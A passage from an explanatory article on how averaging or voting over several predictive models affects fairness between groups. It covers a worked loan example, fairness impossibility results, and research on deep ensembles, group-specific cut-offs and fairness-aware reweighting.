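| Smaller | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Smaller | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All three specialists are calibrated in both groups, and the groups are equally likely to repay. But if the lender approves everyone whose average prediction is at least 0.65, it approves half of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The models have equal weights, but two of the three are informative about the larger group, so the average is more accurate for its members.

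Other equal-weight rules don't help. The logarithmic pool gives the good applicants 0.72 in the larger group and 0.61 in the smaller one, which leads to the same decisions. The median gives everyone in the larger group the right probability and everyone in the smaller group 0.5.

Learned weights can make the problem worse. If C has weight w and the other two models share the rest, the average is off from the true probability by 0.3w in the larger group and by 0.3(1 − w) in the smaller one. The overall Brier score is lowest when w equals the smaller group's share of applicants. If that share is 10%, C gets a weight of 0.1, and the smaller group's averages are 0.53 and 0.47. Compared with equal weights, the overall Brier score improves from 0.173 to 0.168, but the smaller group's score worsens from 0.200 to 0.233. Giving C half of the weight would produce averages of 0.65 and 0.35 in both groups,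 but would worsen the overall score to 0.183.

### Three measures of fairness

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, mean that the lender approves the same share of each group. Equal true-positive rates, or equal opportunity, mean that it approves the same share of those in each group who would repay. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates, so that the lender approves the same share of those in each group who would not repay. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, a fraction p of the people given a repayment probability of p repay.

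The equal-weight average fails all three. The selection rates are 50% and 0%, and the true-positive rates are 80% and 0%. The average is also miscalibrated by different amounts, since applicants given 0.7 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller group both repay 80% of the time. Any average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ loses calibration, but here the loss is twice as large for the smaller group.

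Sometimes no method can satisfy every measure of fairness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too.

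A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positive members and y that of its negative members. If the scores are calibrated, their average equals the base rate:

b = bx + (1 − b)y

Rearranging gives b/(1 − b) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

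The conflict also affects decisions. Suppose every applicant gets the correct repayment probability, but only a quarter of the second group has a probability of 0.8 and the rest have 0.2, so the group's base rate is 35% instead of 50%. With a cut-off of 0.65, the lender approves 50% of the first group and 25% of the second, and the true-positive rates are 80% and 57%. To match the first group's selection rate, the lender would have to approve 50% of the second group. To match its true-positive rate, the lender would have to approve 65%. Both would mean approving many applicants with a repayment probability of only 0.2.

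Kleinberg and colleagues relate their theorem to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

Even when scores are calibrated and all groups share one cut-off, approvals can be more reliable for one group than another. If most approved members of one group score 0.7 and most of another score 0.9, their repayment rates will differ. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that, in general, no useful shared cut-off removes this difference.

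The original loan example has no such conflict, because half of each group repays. Giving every applicant the correct probability would satisfy all three measures, so the combination rule causes all of the unfairness.

### Fair models in an unfair system

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that classifiers that are fair on their own can form an unfair system. They mainly study individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of a positive decision.

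In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for an advertising slot. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.6. The household-goods advertiser wins any tie and bids for the first person with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, because the first buys more household goods. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task, but the system is unfair to the first person as a job seeker. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, some pair of fair classifiers fails in this way under any rule for breaking ties.

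Their fix is to pick one of the tasks at random before looking at the bids, then run only that task's classifier. If each task has an even chance, each person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.30, but the slot stays empty more often.

Fairness can also fail when several classifiers perform the same task. Suppose everyone in one group of students has a 75% chance of admission to a college. In another group, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in, so both groups have an admission rate of 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of the first group get into at least one, compared with 87.5% of the second. Dwork and Ilvento caution against relying on group admission rates here, because the second application brought the students' chances closer together.

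A similar problem can arise when a system averages scores and then applies a cut-off. Suppose two models each give 0.8 to half of every group and 0.2 to the rest. With a cut-off of 0.65, either model alone selects half of each group. The average reaches 0.65 only if both models give a person 0.8. So if the models always agree on members of the first group but their scores are unrelated in the second, the average selects half of the first group and only a quarter of the second.

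The mean score is still 0.5 in both groups, so the gap appears only when the system applies the cut-off. Choosing one of the two models at random for each person would restore equal selection rates, but would lose any accuracy gained by averaging.

### Which groups gain when networks are averaged

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) measured how averaging the predictions of separately trained networks affects different groups. They trained 1,000 networks and averaged their predictions in groups of ten, with equal weights. Some networks predicted age, gender or race from the 108,501 face photographs in FairFace. The researchers also tested these networks on UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs. Other networks predicted whether a chest X-ray showed no abnormality, using the 224,316 X-rays in CheXpert.

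The table gives the gaps between groups, in percentage points, for a typical network and for the average of ten. "Selection" means predicting the answer that counts as positive, and "old" means aged 40 or over.

| Images and prediction | Groups | Selection gap, one network | Selection gap, average | True-positive gap, one network | True-positive gap, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Men and women | 17.3 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 |
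| FairFace, age | White and non-white | 10.7 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| FairFace, gender | Young and old | 14.2 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| UTKFace, age | Men and women | 29.6 | 31.3 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| UTKFace, race | Young and old | 11.8 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| CheXpert, no abnormality | Young and old | 13.8 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 18.2 |

Averaging slightly widened most of these gaps, but most of the unfairness was already present in the single networks. For age predictions on FairFace, averaging raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6% and widened a 17-point selection gap between men and women by about two points. In some tasks, such as predicting gender, it narrowed a gap. Where averaging had an effect, the effect was generally stronger for larger networks.

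Averaging didn't make either group worse off in absolute terms. Accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every task, and no group's true-positive rate fell significantly. In the FairFace age task, the true-positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group could therefore still prefer the average to a single network.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to how much the networks' predictions differ within each group. They measure this as the log of the average probability given to the correct answer, minus the average of the logs. This equals the members' mean log loss minus the linear pool's log loss. If two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the measure is 0.043. If both give 0.7, it is zero, and averaging changes nothing. In the tasks where fairness changed significantly, this measure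 differed substantially between groups.

One test of this explanation used pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input for one group was one picture repeated, while each input for the other group was two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% but widened the gap between the groups' true-positive rates from 8.0 to 13.3 points. Almost all of the gain went to the group with two different pictures.

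In a second version, one group had a picture and random noise, and the other had a picture and a blend of noise and a second picture. With pure noise for both groups, averaging narrowed the gap by 0.4 points. As the second picture became clearer, averaging widened the gap by 1.4, then 3.7 and finally 5.5 points. This fits the explanation well. However, the second picture also gave that group more information, so the experiment didn't vary diversity alone.

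Averaging can be unfair even when the specialists' predictions are equally diverse for both groups. In the loan example, the specialists' mean squared distance from their average is 0.02 in each group, so averaging reduces the squared error by the same amount for both. The smaller group still gets worse predictions because more of its members' predictions come from uninformed models.

### Evidence that averaging can help minorities more

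Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *FAIR-Ensemble*. They usually averaged 20 networks with the same design and training data. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy on the ten classes hardest for a single network by 14% to 29% of its original value, depending on the network design, but by only 1% to 4% on the ten easiest. With one design, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 57.3% on the hardest classes and from 91.5% to 92.9% on the easiest.

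Some of this difference may be due to chance. Ko and colleagues chose the hardest classes by a single network's accuracy, and a class that scored low through bad luck would probably improve anyway. The easiest classes also had little room for improvement.

Their test on photographs of celebrities avoids the selection problem. The networks predicted whether each person was blond. Only 15% were, and only 6% of the blond people were men. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04% and accuracy for blond men from 9.44% to 21.80%. The gain was much larger for blond men, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four out of five of them.

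Ko and colleagues also attribute the result to disagreement among the networks. With one network design on CIFAR-100, pairs of networks disagreed on 39.9% of pictures from the hardest classes and 7.8% from the easiest. The networks made different mistakes on the hard classes, so averaging could correct many of them. Accuracy on these classes also kept improving as the ensemble grew, up to 50 networks with some designs, while average accuracy levelled off after four or five.

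The two studies therefore largely agree that averaging helps most where members disagree and their errors can cancel, which may be in either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group. They differ mainly in what they measured. Ko and colleagues mostly compared accuracy across classes of picture, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues compared groups of people using standard fairness measures. A lender or hospital can't tell from either result what will happen with its own models, so it has to measure the gaps between groups itself.

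### Separate curves and cut-offs for each group

The simplest fix for the loan example is to lower the cut-off to 0.55 for the smaller group, so that the lender approves half of each group. The lender can also recalibrate each group separately. Multiplying the log-odds of the average prediction by 1.64 in the larger group and 3.42 in the smaller one gives the right probabilities in both, so a shared cut-off works again.

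One shared recalibration curve could also map both 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.8, but only because the groups never have the same average. Suppose A and B sometimes give 0.65 to people in the larger group who repay 65% of the time. With C at 0.5, the average for these people is 0.6. The smaller group's good applicants also average 0.6 but repay 80% of the time, so no shared curve can be right for both. Even a separate curve for the smaller group can't help if the lender uses the median, because everyone in that group then has 0.5, and neither a curve nor a cut-off can separate the good applicants from the bad ones.

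Schweighofer and colleagues applied separate cut-offs to their ensembles, using a 2016 method from Hardt and colleagues. The method chooses cut-offs on validation data to keep a fairness gap below a target. For age predictions on FairFace, it lowered the selection gap between men and women from 19.4 to 17.6 points, close to a single network's gap, while accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%. For gender predictions with a target of 5 points, it lowered the selection gap between young and old from 14.2 to 5.5 points, while accuracy fell from 91.3% to 91.1%.

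They suggest that the method suits ensembles because the averages were better calibrated than the single networks, which is common when networks are overconfident. A single network's scores were so close to 0 or 1 that any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy. Moving the cut-off for an average has a more predictable effect.

The cut-offs worked less well on new data. When Schweighofer and colleagues applied FairFace cut-offs to UTKFace, with the same target of 5 points, the selection gap for gender predictions fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points. The method can also widen a gap that is already smaller than the target, as in one case on FairFace where the true-positive gap rose from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

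Separate cut-offs also require knowing each person's group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard method assumes each person's true group, such as a job applicant's gender, is known. Employers or lenders may not have this information, and collecting some of it may be illegal.

Separate cut-offs are also difficult to fit when groups are small, because fitting them requires labelled cases from every group, held out of training. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, argue that this makes separate cut-offs unsuitable for many medical datasets, where holding out cases reduces accuracy most for the groups with the least data. They instead hold out a different set of cases for each network, much as Fredsgaard and Schmidt did, adjust each network for fairness on its own set, and take a majority vote.

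Rystrøm and colleagues show when a minimum true-positive rate carries over from the members to the majority vote. If the members' errors are independent, the rate must be above 50% in every group. If three such members each have a true-positive rate of 70% in one group and 40% in another, voting raises the first rate to 78% and lowers the second to 35%, so the gap grows from 30 to 43 percentage points. The second rate falls because voting makes the members' usual answer more common, and their usual answer for positive cases in that group is wrong.

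They also calculate the safety margin a small group needs. With 50 positive cases in the validation set and 50 in the test set, a true-positive rate of about 66% in validation gives 95% confidence that the test rate will be above 50%. With 20 positive cases in each set, the validation rate must be about 76% to give the same confidence.

Rystrøm and colleagues prefer minimum rates to equal rates partly because a system can equalise rates by treating everyone worse ("levelling down"). In the loan example, a cut-off of 0.75 would equalise selection rates by rejecting everyone.

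### Changing the weights

A gate that distinguishes the two groups could fix the loan example without separate cut-offs. If it gives the informed specialists a total weight of g, the good applicants' average is 0.5 + 0.3g. Under equal weights, g is two thirds in the larger group and one third in the smaller one. A perfect gate sets g to 1 in both groups, so everyone gets the right probability. Good applicants pass the cut-off as long as g is at least one half.

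A gate can be accurate overall and still fail for a small group. If 90% of applicants belong to the larger group, a gate that treats every applicant as a member of that group is right 90% of the time, but it predicts 0.5 for everyone in the smaller group. The lender has to check the gate's errors in each group. If the gate can't use group membership directly, it must infer which specialists are informed from other features, which can act as proxies for the group.

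Reweighting was less successful in Schweighofer and colleagues' ensembles. They drew 2,000 random sets of weights and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data. The chosen weights were close to equal and did no better than equal weights on test data. They also tried giving more weight to fairer networks, but the results depended heavily on one setting and varied greatly between runs. All the networks had the same design and training data, so they probably differed too little in fairness for reweighting to help.

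In *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, Zhao and Ng (2026) combine an accurate model, which stays fixed, with a much simpler one. The simpler model uses only one or two features that are not themselves sensitive, such as years of education for predicting income. The combined prediction is a linear pool of the two, with a weight of α on the accurate model.

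The weight α can be the same for everyone or depend on the person's features. Zhao and Ng choose it to minimise

average departure from the accurate model's predictions + λ × fairness gap

where λ sets how much the gap matters. For yes-or-no predictions, the penalty uses the gap between the groups' mean probabilities. Suppose these means are 0.60 and 0.40 under the accurate model and 0.52 and 0.48 under the simple one. With α = 0.5, the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. With α = 0.25, it falls to 0.08, but the predictions are then mostly those of the simple model.

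Fitting the weights requires data with known groups, but applying the weights does not, which is an advantage over separate cut-offs. However, the penalty would not detect the problem in the loan example, because the mean probability is 0.5 in both groups even though the lender approves 50% of one and none of the other.

Zhao and Ng tested the framework on eight datasets. The results were clearest for predicting law students' first-year grades, where the fairness gap is the difference between men and women in the share of predictions above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. With a random forest as the accurate model, several versions of the framework reduced the gap from about 0.027 to about 0.01, with a modest rise in squared error. For insurance charges, fixed weights barely changed the gap. Input-dependent weights reduced the gap when the accurate model was a neural network but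 not when it was a random forest.

On COMPAS data, input-dependent weights substantially reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell further when Zhao and Ng considered race as well as gender. In a separate test on these data with deeper networks, they compared their framework with FRAPPÉ, a method that adds a correction to the original prediction. Their framework had smaller gaps between groups and was 65.0% accurate, compared with 60.2% (plus or minus about 4.5 points) for FRAPPÉ.

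Zhao and Ng ran other fairness methods for comparison. The table gives four of their results for a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The selection gap is the difference in selection rates between men and women. The error-rate gap is the difference between men and women in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates, whichever is larger.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Selection gap (points) | Error-rate gap (points) |
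|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option: changes decisions on uncertain cases | 78.4 | 4.1 | 19.2 |
| Calibrated equalized odds: adjusts the finished predictions | 83.2 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Reductions: trains the model under a fairness constraint | 83.9 | 1.9 | 30.4 |
| HGR: penalises the link between errors and gender in training | 84.2 | 13.3 | 5.4 |

The last two rows show the conflict between fairness measures on real data. Reductions nearly equalised selection rates but left a large gap in error rates, while HGR did the opposite at almost the same accuracy.

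For some value of λ, Zhao and Ng's framework did at least as well as each of the first two methods on all three measures and better on at least one. It did not do so against the last two. Across four datasets and two kinds of accurate model, it beat the other methods by this standard in about half of the comparisons. That count favors the framework, because a win at any tested value of λ counted, whereas a real user has to choose λ before seeing the test results. One of the datasets had only 200 test cases.

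Weights fitted for fairness on past data can be unfair on new data, just as weights fitted for accuracy can be inaccurate. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives upper limits on how unfair a majority vote can be on new cases and presents a method for learning the vote by minimising those limits. So far, the method covers only yes-or-no predictions and two groups.
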